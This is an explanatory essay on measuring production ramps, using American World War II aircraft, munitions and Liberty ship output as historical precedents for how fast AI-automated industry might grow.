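# Wartime mobilization and rapid industrialization as precedents for AI-driven production growth

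## What is a production ramp, and how can ramps be compared?

A production ramp is a sustained rise in the rate at which factories, shipyards or mines turn out a product, measured in physical units per month or year. Examples include American aircraft production between 1940 and 1944, Japanese steelmaking after 1950, and Chinese solar panel manufacturing in this century. Historians study ramps to learn how quickly a country can arm itself or industrialise, and what runs short when it tries. Ramps differ in product, size and length, so comparing them requires defining some terms. A poorly chosen measure can make a ramp look several times faster than it was.

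AI is a new reason to study production ramps. Developers can deploy better software almost at once, but, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better hardware typically has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If AI could direct physical work, or perform it through robots, those cycles might shorten and output might grow far faster than it does now. Nobody can observe such an economy yet, so past ramps are the main evidence on how fast industry can expand.

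The boldest form of this idea is the industrial explosion, the hypothesis that automated industry would grow at an accelerating rate by building more automated industry. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth could accelerate because labour would no longer limit it. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so countries that kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers. Full automation, the assumed state in which AI and robots can do all the work that people do in production, would end that shortage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year.

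### Rates, stocks and doubling times

A rate of output is a flow, such as 500 trucks a month. A stock is what exists at a given moment, such as 20,000 trucks on the road. The two can grow at very different speeds. If there are 1,000 robots and a plant makes 1,000 more each year, the stock doubles in the first year while the rate of output stays the same. Some robot forecasts measure the stock and others the flow. Forethought tracks how long the world's number of robots takes to double, which most recently took six years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) tracks how many robots factories make in a year.

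Suppose output rises from Q₀ to Q₁ units a month over a time t. Then:

- growth factor: F = Q₁ / Q₀
- annual growth rate: F^(1/t) − 1, with t in years
- doubling time: t / log₂(F)

The term log₂(F) is the number of doublings in F. Suppose a plant's output rises from 10 to 80 units a month over one year. F is then 8, which is three doublings (10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80), so the doubling time is 12 / 3 = 4 months. The annual growth rate is 700%.

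Doubling times make it possible to compare an eighteen-month ramp with a twenty-year one. But each is an average between two chosen dates, so a ramp that doubled every four months at first and every two years later can yield almost any figure in between, depending on the dates. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and super-exponential if it keeps shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "super-exponential" for a phase in which the growth rate climbs continuously. Strictly, only super-exponential growth is an explosion. Binder's yearly doubling is exponential because it assumes that technology doesn't improve. Forethought gets accelerating growth by adding that robots become easier to build as factories make more of them.

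Published growth rates also follow different conventions. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer technical analysis, uses continuous rates, in which 0.61 per year means a rise of 84% over the year and a doubling time of 1.1 years (ln 2 / 0.61). Denain and Rivière use annual multipliers. In their data, American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8-fold a year after it, an acceleration of 2.2 times (2.8 / 1.25). The doubling time, however, fell from 37 months to 8, a factor of more than four. Both calculations are correct, but an acceleration of 2.2 times should not be read as a rough halving of the doubling time.

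### Three ways to make more

A manager who wants more output next month can use the existing plant more intensively, with longer workweeks, extra shifts and fewer idle machines. The average week of American airframe workers rose from about 41 hours in January 1940 to 49 in January 1942, according to figures Levenson (1944) compiled for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*. This method is the quickest but has the strictest limit. A week has 168 hours, so a plant that already runs 84 hours a week can at most double its running time, and in practice it will fall short because cutting tools wear out and equipment has to cool.

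Conversion turns existing plants, workers and materials from one product to another. During the war, many American car plants began making wing sections, fuselage sections and tail assemblies. Levenson reports that by the time employment in aircraft-engine plants peaked, half of the workers there were under automobile management. Conversion avoids putting up a new building, but it still takes time. Denain and Rivière report that Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant from combustion cars to electric ones. A converted plant also stops making its previous product, so a country's tank output can rise sharply while its total factory output does not.

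Capacity expansion means building new plants and machines. It has the longest lead time, which is the delay between deciding to make something and delivering it. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. American airframe makers went from 21 facilities in January 1940 to 54 by December 1942.

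Most large ramps combine all of these methods. At any moment, one input is the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage sets the rate of output. For humanoid robots, it would currently be the precision gear units in the joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times current output.

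Only capacity expansion can build on itself, because a new machine-tool factory can equip the next factory. Extra shifts are limited by the hours in a day, and conversion is limited by the number of plants available to convert. The industrial explosion hypothesis is about capacity expansion, so a ramp that relied mostly on overtime and converted car plants is weaker evidence for it.

### One product, one industry, all industry

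Growth rates can describe one product (a type of bomber), one industry (aircraft) or all industry together, and they are usually lower for broader categories. In a hypothetical country, industry makes goods worth 100,000 a month, and one product accounts for 100 of that, or 0.1%. Output of that product grows thirtyfold in three years, to 3,000 a month, doubling about every seven months. If everything else stays the same, total output rises 2.9%, to 102,900, and at that pace it would take about 73 years to double. If factories achieved the ramp by converting from other products, total output may not have changed at all.

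The product in this example had a low base, meaning a starting output so small that it could grow by a large factor with few resources. A second thirtyfold rise would require far more steel, electricity and workers than the first, because it would bring output to 90,000, nine-tenths of everything the country made at the outset.

Data on robot production show the effect. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Denain and Rivière find that the figure was doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, an older product with some 570,000 units made a year, was doubling about every eight years. If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, factories would be making around 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière calculate this figure but put little trust in it, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because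 most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity.

### Counting, weighing and pricing

Counting units works well as long as the unit stays the same, but the mix and size of American military aircraft changed during World War II. Trainers fell from almost half of deliveries in 1941 to 8% in 1944, while heavy bombers rose from less than 2% to 16%, according to yearly figures in *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime tables. Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020) quotes the historian Irving Holley, who wrote that a heavy bomber took up to four times as many engines and propellers as a fighter. Bombers also grew, from an average of 7,709 pounds in 1940 to more than 20,000 in 1945.

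Levenson therefore preferred to measure output by weight. Between January 1941 and May 1944, monthly deliveries rose from 1,012 aircraft to 8,902, or about ninefold. The weight of airframes delivered each month, including spare parts, rose from 3.4 million pounds to 102.4 million, or thirtyfold. Measured by total labour cost, the ramp was only about tenfold, because labour cost per pound fell to about a third over the same years.

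Comparing products by weight can also mislead. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses weight to estimate how many robots the world's car plants could make if they were converted. He assumes 90 million cars at 1,500 kg each, robots at 80 kg each, and half the capacity lost in conversion, which gives about 840 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and estimate that a humanoid factory makes 0.09 robots per square foot a year, against 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. At that density, the same car plants would make only about 80 million robots a year. Their humanoid figure relies heavily on one company's production target, which they discount, so it is far from solid. Even so, weight probably overstates how many robots the plants could make, because a humanoid is light but contains 20 to 40 precision gear units, and its weight doesn't reflect the work of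 assembling them.

Measuring the output of all industry together requires prices, because there is no other way to add aircraft to shoes. But relative prices change over time, so measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. For example, a workshop might make one engine at $100 and ten pumps at $10 each. Years later it makes 100 engines and 20 pumps, and both now sell for $10 each. At the old prices, its output has grown from $200 to $10,200, a factor of 51. At the new prices, it has grown from $110 to $1,200, a factor of about 11. The goods whose output grows most tend to be the ones whose prices fall most, so early prices give the fastest-growing goods more weight than later prices do. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who measured it in American machinery. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*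 (Dikhanov, 1999) reprints his result. With 1899 output set at 100, output in 1939 was 1,542 in 1899 prices and 198 in 1939 prices. Gerschenkron saw no point in averaging the two figures, because he thought an average only disguised the difference.

| Ramp | Yardstick | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, January 1941 to May 1944 | Number delivered | 8.8 | 13 months |
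| US military aircraft, January 1941 to May 1944 | Airframe weight | 30 | 8 months |
| US machinery, 1899 to 1939 | Value at 1899 prices | 15.4 | 10 years |
| US machinery, 1899 to 1939 | Value at 1939 prices | 2.0 | 41 years |

Binder avoids money values in the AI case. If machines made everything, including more machines, the prices used to calculate those values would collapse. He also argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. Agriculture shows how money values can hide growth in output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American farming became vastly more productive but shrank to less than 1% of GDP.

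### Learning curves and total factor productivity

People get quicker at making a thing by making it. The learning curve is the fall in labour hours or cost per unit as the cumulative number of units rises, and its usual form is

h(N) = h₁ × N^(−b)

where h₁ is the number of hours that the first unit takes, h(N) the number that the Nth takes, and b the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of N multiplies the hours by 2^(−b), so the fall per doubling is 1 − 2^(−b). With b at 0.32 the fall is 20%. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the 1,024th about 107. Those ten doublings needed about a thousand units, and the next ten would need about a million. Learning is therefore a strong force early in a ramp and a slow one later, unless output itself keeps multiplying.

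Solar panels are the usual benchmark, with costs falling about 20% per doubling, and Todd cites estimates from 5% to 40% for other industries. These rates are rough. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 20% figure for solar, but it also reports that the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. Those round numbers imply a fall of about 27% per doubling. Forethought states the same quantity as the number of doublings needed to halve the cost, which is 1/b, so a 20% fall per doubling means about three. Its figures for other sectors run from 0.2 for computer chips, a famous outlier, to as many as ten in some chemical, energy and agricultural industries. Its only estimate for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gave no raw data.

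Hours per unit can fall without any learning if the plant buys better machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, separates these effects. Suppose 100 workers with 100 machines make 1,000 units, and labour counts for 70% of the combined input and capital for 30%. The owner doubles the number of machines, and output rises to 1,300. Output per worker is up by 30%, but the combined input has risen by 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23), so TFP is up by only about 6%. The rest of the gain comes from capital deepening, an increase in the machinery and plant available to each worker.

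Levenson's aircraft figures are enough for half of this calculation. Between January 1941 and May 1944, employment, including subcontractors, rose 6.6-fold, and the weight of aircraft delivered per employee each month rose 4.6-fold, from 21 pounds to 96. The product of these two increases is the thirtyfold ramp. In 1941, part of the gain per employee came from longer hours. Dividing the rest between learning and new equipment would require data on the plants' capital, but Levenson counted only workers.

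## How fast did American war production grow between 1940 and 1944?

The thirtyfold rise in aircraft deliveries by weight was part of a broader increase in munitions production, which grew about 26-fold in the three years to July 1943. In wartime statistics, "munitions" means all finished military goods, including ships, trucks, guns and ammunition. The American economy as a whole grew by roughly a fifth between 1941 and 1944, and the output of industrial materials such as steel and lumber had almost stopped growing by the time the country entered the war. Much of the growth in munitions came from factories switching to military goods.

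### From the 50,000-plane request to the peak

In May 1940, as the German army overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American factories delivered 450 military aircraft that month. Many people thought the request wildly unrealistic, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, which oversaw the programme from early 1942. The industry first reached the pace Roosevelt wanted in August 1942, when it delivered 4,276 aircraft by the monthly counts in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Monthly deliveries had doubled a little over three times in 27 months, or about once every eight months.

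American war production began to grow well before the United States entered the war. Britain was already buying American aircraft, and the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the government send arms to its allies without immediate payment. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the country had to equip a huge army and navy of its own. Munitions output reached about $5 billion a month in the summer of 1943 and stayed near that rate through 1944.

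The dollar figures in the table below come from the War Production Board and use August 1943 unit costs throughout, so price changes do not affect them. Aircraft numbers come from *Aircraft and Equipment*. The weights combine Levenson's monthly figures for 1941 to 1943 with totals for 1940 and 1944 from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces.

| Year | All munitions ($bn) | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million lb) | Ships ($bn) | Combat and motor vehicles ($bn) |
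|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | – | 6,028 | 25 | – | – |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 19,445 | 89 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 47,675 | 316 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 85,433 | 761 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 95,272 | 1,101 | 13.8 | 5.4 |

Vehicle production peaked a year before other war production. Factories made 17,565 tanks in 1944. By then the army needed fewer vehicles of some types, and manufacturers were struggling to make enough of others, such as the heaviest trucks. Shipyards delivered almost 16.5 million tons of merchant ships that year, many of them Liberty ships built to a standard design. That brought the three-year total to almost 44 million tons, which the War Production Board compared to a fleet four times the size of the one the country had when it entered the war.

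### The doubling time changed from year to year

Munitions output in fixed dollars grew nearly thirtyfold between August 1940 and August 1943, according to *U.S. War Production* (1943), an article in the Dominion newspaper about the board's report for August 1943. That is almost five doublings in 36 months, or about one every seven months.

Growth accelerated until mid-1942 and then slowed. Geoffrey Moore's *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War* (1944) cites the board's monthly munitions index at several dates, from which the pace in each year can be calculated. Output rose 2.8-fold between July 1940 and July 1941, a doubling time of eight months. Over the next twelve months, which included Pearl Harbor, it rose 5.3-fold, doubling every five months. The year after that it rose 1.75-fold, a doubling time of fifteen months. Between 1943 and 1944 the annual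 total grew by only 9%, a rate at which doubling would take about eight years.

The starting level is also uncertain, and because it is so low, a small disagreement about it changes the growth factor a great deal. In its report on 1944, the War Production Board put munitions output in 1940 at $500 million a month. If that is right, output grew only about tenfold by the summer of 1943, and the doubling time was closer to eleven months than seven. But that round figure is hard to reconcile with the board's own index, in which average output in 1941 was three times the level of July 1940. The dollar figures for 1941 average about $700 million a month, only 40% more than $500 million. The index looks more trustworthy, since the weight of aircraft delivered more than tripled between 1940 and 1941.

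Output stopped rising in 1944 both because the armed services wanted less and because workers were scarce. The published totals do not separate the two causes, so the plateau also does not show how much American industry could have made. In January of that year the munitions programme called for $68.8 billion of goods, and by December the armed services had cut it to $62.1 billion. The War Production Board attributed the cuts in aircraft partly to lower combat losses than planners had expected, and partly to design changes and shortages of workers and components.

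### Weapons grew quickly, materials slowly

Growth rates varied enormously between products. Every row of the next table covers the same three years, and all figures except airframe weight come from the War Production Board.

| Output, 1941 to 1944 | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Landing craft (displacement tons) | 189 | 5 months |
| Synthetic rubber (tons) | 90 | 6 months |
| Aircraft (airframe weight) | 12 | 10 months |
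| All munitions (fixed prices) | 7.2 | 13 months |
| Aluminium (pounds) | 2.7 | 25 months |
| Gross national product (1939 prices) | 1.2 | 11 years |
| Steel (tons) | 1.08 | 26 years |

Production of landing craft and synthetic rubber started from very low levels. Shipyards built only 8,000 tons of landing craft in 1941 and about 1.5 million tons in 1944, which was still a small fraction of merchant ship tonnage. By contrast, steelmakers already produced 83 million tons of ingots in 1941, and their annual output rose by 7 million tons by 1944.

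Moore measured materials more broadly in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials* (1944). His index combined 47 commodities, including metals, fuels, textiles, lumber and processed foods, weighted by their 1939 values. With 1939 as 100, the index rose to 115 in 1940 and 135 in 1941, and was still 135 in 1942. A similar monthly index, which he derived from Federal Reserve data, was 139 in November 1941 and 136 in July 1943. The munitions index rose almost sixfold over the same period.

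Materials output did not grow unusually fast in wartime, even before it levelled off. Moore found that it rose 32% in the first three years of World War I, about the same as in the first three years of World War II, or roughly 10% a year. During the recovery from the Great Depression, between 1932 and 1937, it grew an average of 12% a year.

### How munitions could grow without more materials

The simplest explanation is that the country diverted resources from civilian goods to the war. The War Production Board estimated that by 1944 the armed services and the merchant shipbuilding programme were taking 55% of the country's carbon steel, 75% of its alloy steel and 78% of its aluminium. Households could buy very few cars or refrigerators. At 1939 prices, their spending on durable goods fell from $6.0 billion in 1941 to $2.3 billion in 1944.

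War output rose from 11% of gross national product in 1941 to 43% in 1944. At 1939 prices, it grew by $44 billion while non-war output fell by $20 billion. On this accounting, a little under half of the increase in war output replaced non-war output, and the rest was growth in total output. Total consumer spending, also at 1939 prices, fell by only 2%, because people bought more services and about as much food. Most of the fall in non-war output must therefore have been elsewhere, chiefly in private investment, as the country put off building and equipment that it would ordinarily have bought.

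The other part of the explanation is that each ton of material went into more elaborate goods. A bomber takes far more work per pound than most peacetime products. Moore estimated that total hours worked in manufacturing, mining and construction rose about 65% between 1939 and 1942, almost twice as much as the output of materials. Some of the extra hours may have been due to lower efficiency. He could not tell how many, because converted factories no longer made the same goods as before.

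That problem makes any figure for total industrial output doubtful. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production rose 68% between 1939 and 1942, but 36% if its estimates based on hours worked are excluded. The difference came mostly from machinery and transport equipment. The Federal Reserve had no continuous series of products to count in these industries, so it multiplied hours worked by an assumed output per hour that rose steadily. If a car worker started making tanks, the Federal Reserve in effect assumed that an hour spent on tanks was worth slightly more than an earlier hour spent on cars.

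Moore showed how much depended on such assumptions, using a survey of 35 metalworking industries. Their employment rose 85% between June 1940 and April 1943. By then, 58% of the workers were in plants that had changed their main product so completely that statisticians would have put them in a different industry. For washing machines the figure was 100%. Suppose that output per worker rose 20% in the plants that had not converted:

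- If workers in converted plants each produced four-fifths as much as the others, total output rose 96%.
- If they produced the same amount, it rose 122%.
- If they produced five-fourths as much, it rose 154%.

Moore thought one could justify any of these assumptions, and concluded that it was better to give up measuring total industrial output across the conversion. He also seriously doubted the official estimates of national product. The estimate that the whole economy grew by a fifth is therefore rough, though no plausible correction would bring it close to the growth in munitions.

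### How much slack was left by 1941?

An economy coming out of a depression can grow quickly by putting idle plants and people back to work. If American war production grew mainly this way, it would be weak evidence of how fast an economy already at full capacity can expand.

Materials producers had less idle plant in 1939 than one might expect during the Depression. Moore used the previous peak as a rough guide to capacity, reasoning that plants which had produced the 1937 output could presumably do so again. Returning to that level would have required a 23% rise in output from 1938, but only a 3% rise from 1939. This method misses capacity that was already idle in 1937, and there was probably a good deal of it, since only 88% of the labour force had jobs that year. The later 35% rise in output is also evidence that plants had more than 3% spare capacity, or that companies added capacity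 quickly.

Workers were easier to find. Moore used estimates that 84% of the labour force was employed in 1939, 86% in 1940 and 94% in 1941. The War Production Board's figures put unemployment in 1941 somewhat higher, at 5 million people, or 9% of a labour force that included the military. Unemployment fell to 2.4 million in 1942 and 840,000 in 1944.

By late 1941 the materials industries had little spare capacity, but several million people were still looking for work. They were too few to fill the armed forces, which grew by almost 10 million between 1941 and 1944, more than twice the fall in unemployment. The country managed this because the labour force, including the military, grew from 55.7 million to 64 million as people who had not been looking for work took jobs or enlisted. Combined employment in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by only 3.3 million before peaking in 1943.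 By Levenson's count, aircraft production alone employed about 2.1 million people late that year, up from fewer than 100,000 in January 1940.

Idle resources explain much of the growth up to 1941, but much less of the fastest phase, in the year to July 1942, when munitions output more than quintupled and the output of materials did not grow.

### The car industry and Willow Run

Car makers had the factories, machine tools and managers that the munitions programme needed, but they did not convert while they could still sell cars. During 1940 and much of 1941, many small suppliers preferred civilian work to the risk of a munitions contract, according to *The Production Record*. Aircraft companies hesitated to subcontract because a subcontractor might learn enough to become a competitor. After Pearl Harbor, the government cut back civilian production, and the suppliers had little choice but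 to take munitions work.

Engines suited the car industry well because they were small enough to move easily between machines, their design changed relatively little, and the services wanted huge numbers of them. According to Levenson, Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash made Pratt & Whitney engines; Chrysler and Studebaker made Wright engines; and Packard made the Rolls-Royce Merlin. Annual output of military engines rose from fewer than 16,000 in 1940 to about 257,000 in 1944.

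Complete aircraft were harder. Before the war, an order for fifty planes was large, and skilled mechanics assembled each one, adjusting parts until they fitted. Ford set out to build B-24 heavy bombers on a full assembly line from the beginning, at Willow Run, a new plant near Detroit. It transferred its management and methods from car production but did not convert an existing factory.

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in April 1941, and by the end of 1942 the military had accepted 24 bombers from it. *The Production Record* attributes the slow start to the difficulty of adapting car-making methods to airframes, and notes that Ford needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. Acceptances rose to 1,291 in 1943 and to 3,991 in 1944, when they averaged about 330 a month. The plant took around three years from groundbreaking to reach its full rate, by which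 time it was delivering about a quarter of the country's heavy bombers.

According to the plant counts in *Aircraft and Equipment*, the San Diego factory of Consolidated, which designed the B-24, delivered 1,123 of the bombers in 1942, while Ford delivered 24. San Diego had already been making the B-24 in 1940, and Ford did not overtake it until 1944. But Consolidated's new plant at Fort Worth delivered only nine B-24s in 1942 and 1,123 in 1943, slightly fewer than Willow Run. Experience with aircraft evidently did not remove the delay of starting a new factory.

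Assembly lines also needed stable designs, but combat repeatedly showed that the planes needed changes. The Army Air Forces therefore let factories build a standard model and sent the finished planes to separate modification centres, which added guns, armour, fuel tanks or radar. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. *The Production Record* puts the extra work at between a dozen and many hundreds of hours per plane. Monthly counts of factory deliveries therefore include many aircraft that were not yet ready for combat.

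### New plants, mostly at public expense

Private companies had good reason not to build factories for a war that might end before the factories paid for themselves. The government paid much of the cost directly. It also let companies that built war plants deduct the cost from their taxable income over five years, much faster than usual.

The War Production Board valued all new facilities at $16.7 billion in 1941, of which the federal government paid for $5.1 billion. The federal share was $14.0 billion of $21.8 billion in 1942, $9.6 billion of $15.0 billion in 1943 and $3.5 billion of $9.3 billion in 1944. Over the four years, the federal government paid for about $32 billion, or half of the total. The board counted roads, housing and hospitals as facilities, so these figures cover more than factories.

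Spending on facilities peaked in 1942, but munitions output kept rising until late 1943 or early 1944. Large plants took one to two years to start operating, and building them used steel and workers that were also needed for weapons. As construction declined, both became available for weapons production. A country that builds factories as fast as it can will therefore make fewer finished goods at first than one that only works its existing plants harder.

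New plants raised annual American magnesium production to nearly fifty times its 1939 level by 1944. In the week after Pearl Harbor, planners who needed the metal for incendiary bombs set out to build enough capacity for about 49 million pounds a month, more than American plants had made in a typical year. Monthly output peaked at 42 million pounds in January 1944. Demand then fell so sharply that the War Production Board scheduled only about 7.5 million pounds a month for 1945. Aluminium followed a similar course, and about half of the country's ingot capacity closed during 1944.

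The mix of new and converted plants varied by industry. Floor space in the aircraft industry grew perhaps twelvefold, according to *The Production Record*, so much of the growth in aircraft production came from added capacity. In metalworking as a whole, more than half of the workforce was in converted plants.

### Britain

Britain entered the war more than two years before the United States and began expanding its war production earlier. In the historian Mark Harrison's index, British munitions output rose fourfold in eighteen months, doubling every nine months on average. The American index rose 5.3-fold in its fastest twelve months.

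American munitions output grew faster partly because it had more room to grow. By the War Production Board's estimates, the United States made about an eighth of the combat munitions produced by all the major belligerents in 1941, and more than two-fifths in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944 its output of these goods rose 2.1-fold, while that of its allies, including Britain and the Soviet Union, rose by 29%. But by 1944 the United States was devoting almost a quarter of its national product to combat munitions, nearly as large a share as Britain, the Soviet Union or Germany, and its output had levelled off too.

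## How were Liberty ships built so quickly, and how much of it was learning?

The Liberty ship, a plain cargo carrier 441 feet long with a top speed of eleven knots, was the most common American merchant ship of the war. American yards built about 2,700 of them in four years, a record for any large ship design. At the California Shipbuilding yard in Los Angeles, known as Calship, the first one took 1.735 million hours of labour and the last took 475,000. Economists long regarded that fall as the best evidence that people become more productive simply by repeating a job. How much of the fall came from practice rather than equipment matters because a yard gains experience only as it builds ships, whereas a planner with enough money can order cranes and welding machines before work starts.

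### An old design for new yards

Between 1922 and 1937, American yards built only two ocean-going dry-cargo freighters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1944) wrote that shipbuilding on any important scale had practically disappeared from the Pacific coast and did not return until about 1938. Several of the largest Liberty yards were later built there.

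The Liberty ship's design came from Britain. In September 1940, when German submarines were sinking dozens of British freighters, Britain sent a group of shipbuilders to the United States with plans for an old-fashioned cargo ship. Its steam engine was heavy but simple enough for a good blacksmith to repair. The Americans would have preferred a turbine, but turbines need precision gears, and gear-cutting machines were scarce. Established yards were full of warship orders, so the British turned to Todd Shipyards, a ship-repair company, and a group of construction companies led by Henry Kaiser, who had helped build the Hoover Dam. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the agency responsible for merchant shipbuilding, adopted the design with few changes.

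Because the ships were nearly identical, the commission could buy parts from 500 plants in 32 states and send them to whichever yard needed them. Yards could also divide skilled work into small tasks that a newcomer could learn in months. Clay Bedford, who ran Kaiser's yards at Richmond, California, recalled that about 20 of his 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters.

Welding suited these workers better than riveting, the traditional way to join a ship's plates. A riveting crew heated each rivet red hot, pushed it through a hole and hammered it tight, hundreds of thousands of times per ship. Welding was faster and easier to teach, and it made the hull lighter. Each Liberty had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders supplied about a third of the direct labour.

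### Why berths set a yard's output

Workers assemble a ship on a berth called a way, from which it slides into the water. Each way holds one ship at a time, so the time a ship spends there limits what the yard can make:

ships launched per month = number of ways × 30 / days on the way

Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021) reports that time on the ways fell by 80% on average between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, so a yard could launch five times as many ships without adding ways. In mid-1943, Oregon Shipbuilding in Portland took 17 days per round, and with eleven ways it could launch about 19 ships a month.

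Yards saved this time mainly by building large sections of each ship away from the ways. Crews welded steel plates into sections of up to 45 tons in shops and open areas behind the ways, and cranes lifted the finished sections onto the hull. About 80% of a Liberty's steel was already in sections before the yard laid its keel, the first piece on the way. This let more people work on one ship at once. Crews could also turn a section over so that welders worked downward on a flat surface, which is much easier than welding overhead. At Richmond, pipefitters assembled the engine-room piping around a wooden dummy of the engine. American yards had tried mass production in World War I, but their cranes could lift only a few tons, so crews did most of the assembly inside the cramped hull. Time magazine reported during World War II that West Coast yards in the first war had averaged 309 days from keel-laying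 to delivery, against a standard of 105 days for the larger Liberty.

Prefabrication also makes some published build times look shorter than they were, because the count usually starts when the keel is laid and leaves out the fabrication done before then. Naval Gazing estimates that a typical Liberty ship in 1943 took 85 days, of which 35 were for fabrication, 40 on the ways and 10 for fitting out.

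The most famous record took this method to an extreme. In November 1942, Richmond's Yard No. 2 launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and fifteen hours after laying its keel, and delivered it three days later. Crews had finished more than half of the welding and riveting beforehand, and the deckhouse arrived complete with coat hangers and inkwells. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, a draft paper based on the Maritime Commission's records, calls it a publicity stunt and notes that the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. Invention & Technology defends the exercise, saying that it used fewer labour hours than earlier ships, even counting the preparations, and that later ships spent almost a quarter less time on the ways. The stunt may have taught the yard something, but it doesn't show how fast a yard could deliver ships month after month.

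### Deliveries and labour hours

Yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day in 1943, or about 1,240 that year, nearly half of all ever built. By Naval Gazing's calculation, every ten days of deliveries matched the cargo capacity of all the large merchant ships built in the United States in 1939. That is a 36-fold increase in annual output in four years, or a doubling time of about nine months, from a very low base.

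American deliveries of merchant ships of all types rose from 8 million tons in 1942 to 20 million in 1943, according to Invention & Technology. Deliveries fell in 1944, when yards were switching to the faster but more complex Victory ship.

Sources differ slightly on how many Liberty ships were built. Invention & Technology counts 2,708 from eighteen yards, and Naval Gazing gives the same total. Thompson counts 2,580 standard cargo ships from sixteen yards, plus 119 tankers, coal carriers and other variants, for a total of 2,699.

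The next table uses Thompson's data for the four largest yards. Days are counted from keel-laying to delivery. The last column is calculated from the hours for the first and last ships.

| Yard | Hours, first ship (thousands) | Hours, last ship | Hours, record ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship | Days, record ship | Fall in hours per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735 | 475 | 406 | 273 | 48 | 31 | 14% |
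| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 | 159 | 27 | 7 | 13% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 465 | 412 | 244 | 40 | 28 | 10–11% |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 294 | 253 | 25 | 20 | 8% |

Calship built 336 Libertys, and 336 is about 8.4 doublings of one. Hours fell to 27% of their starting level, and a fall of 14% repeated 8.4 times gives that result. (Bethlehem-Fairfield's rate is a range because Thompson lists 284 Libertys for the yard but ranks Calship only third, which would require a higher number.)

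These rates depend heavily on which ship is counted as the last. Oregon's last Liberty, for example, took 80% more hours than its best. Calship set its record in June 1943, after roughly 190 ships, and its hours fell by about 17% per doubling up to that point. The price the Maritime Commission paid fell much less than the hours, from $3.8 million for Calship's first ship to $2.7 million for its last, presumably because steel and engines did not become cheaper in the same way.

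### The case for learning

Searle (1946) was the first economist to draw attention to the pattern, in *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs*. Using data for individual yards, he found that each doubling of cumulative output reduced hours per ship by 12 to 24%, as Thompson reports.

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate experience from better equipment and general technical progress, using a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. He fitted it to fifteen yards:

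y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here y is a yard's deliveries in a month, W is the number of ways it was operating, L is the hours its employees worked, and Y is its cumulative deliveries. A is a constant, and the term with t captures any steady technical progress over time. The exponent γ measures learning, and is zero if past production makes no difference. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, so a yard that had doubled its cumulative output could deliver 17% more with the same ways and labour (2^0.23 = 1.17). This is equivalent to about 15% fewer hours per ship, close to Calship's 14%. After he controlled for experience, the passage of time had no significant effect.

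Robert Lucas, a leading growth theorist, later called the Liberty ship data the best evidence he knew about productivity gains on the job. He was impressed by how clean the experiment seemed, with many yards building the same ship in the same way.

### What else changed in the yards

Thompson went back to the Maritime Commission's files and found that Liberty ship production was a less clean experiment than it had seemed. Rapping had no figures for capital, so he used the number of shipbuilding ways instead, which hardly changed at any one yard. He had also assumed that technology improved at a steady rate and that the quality of the ships stayed the same.

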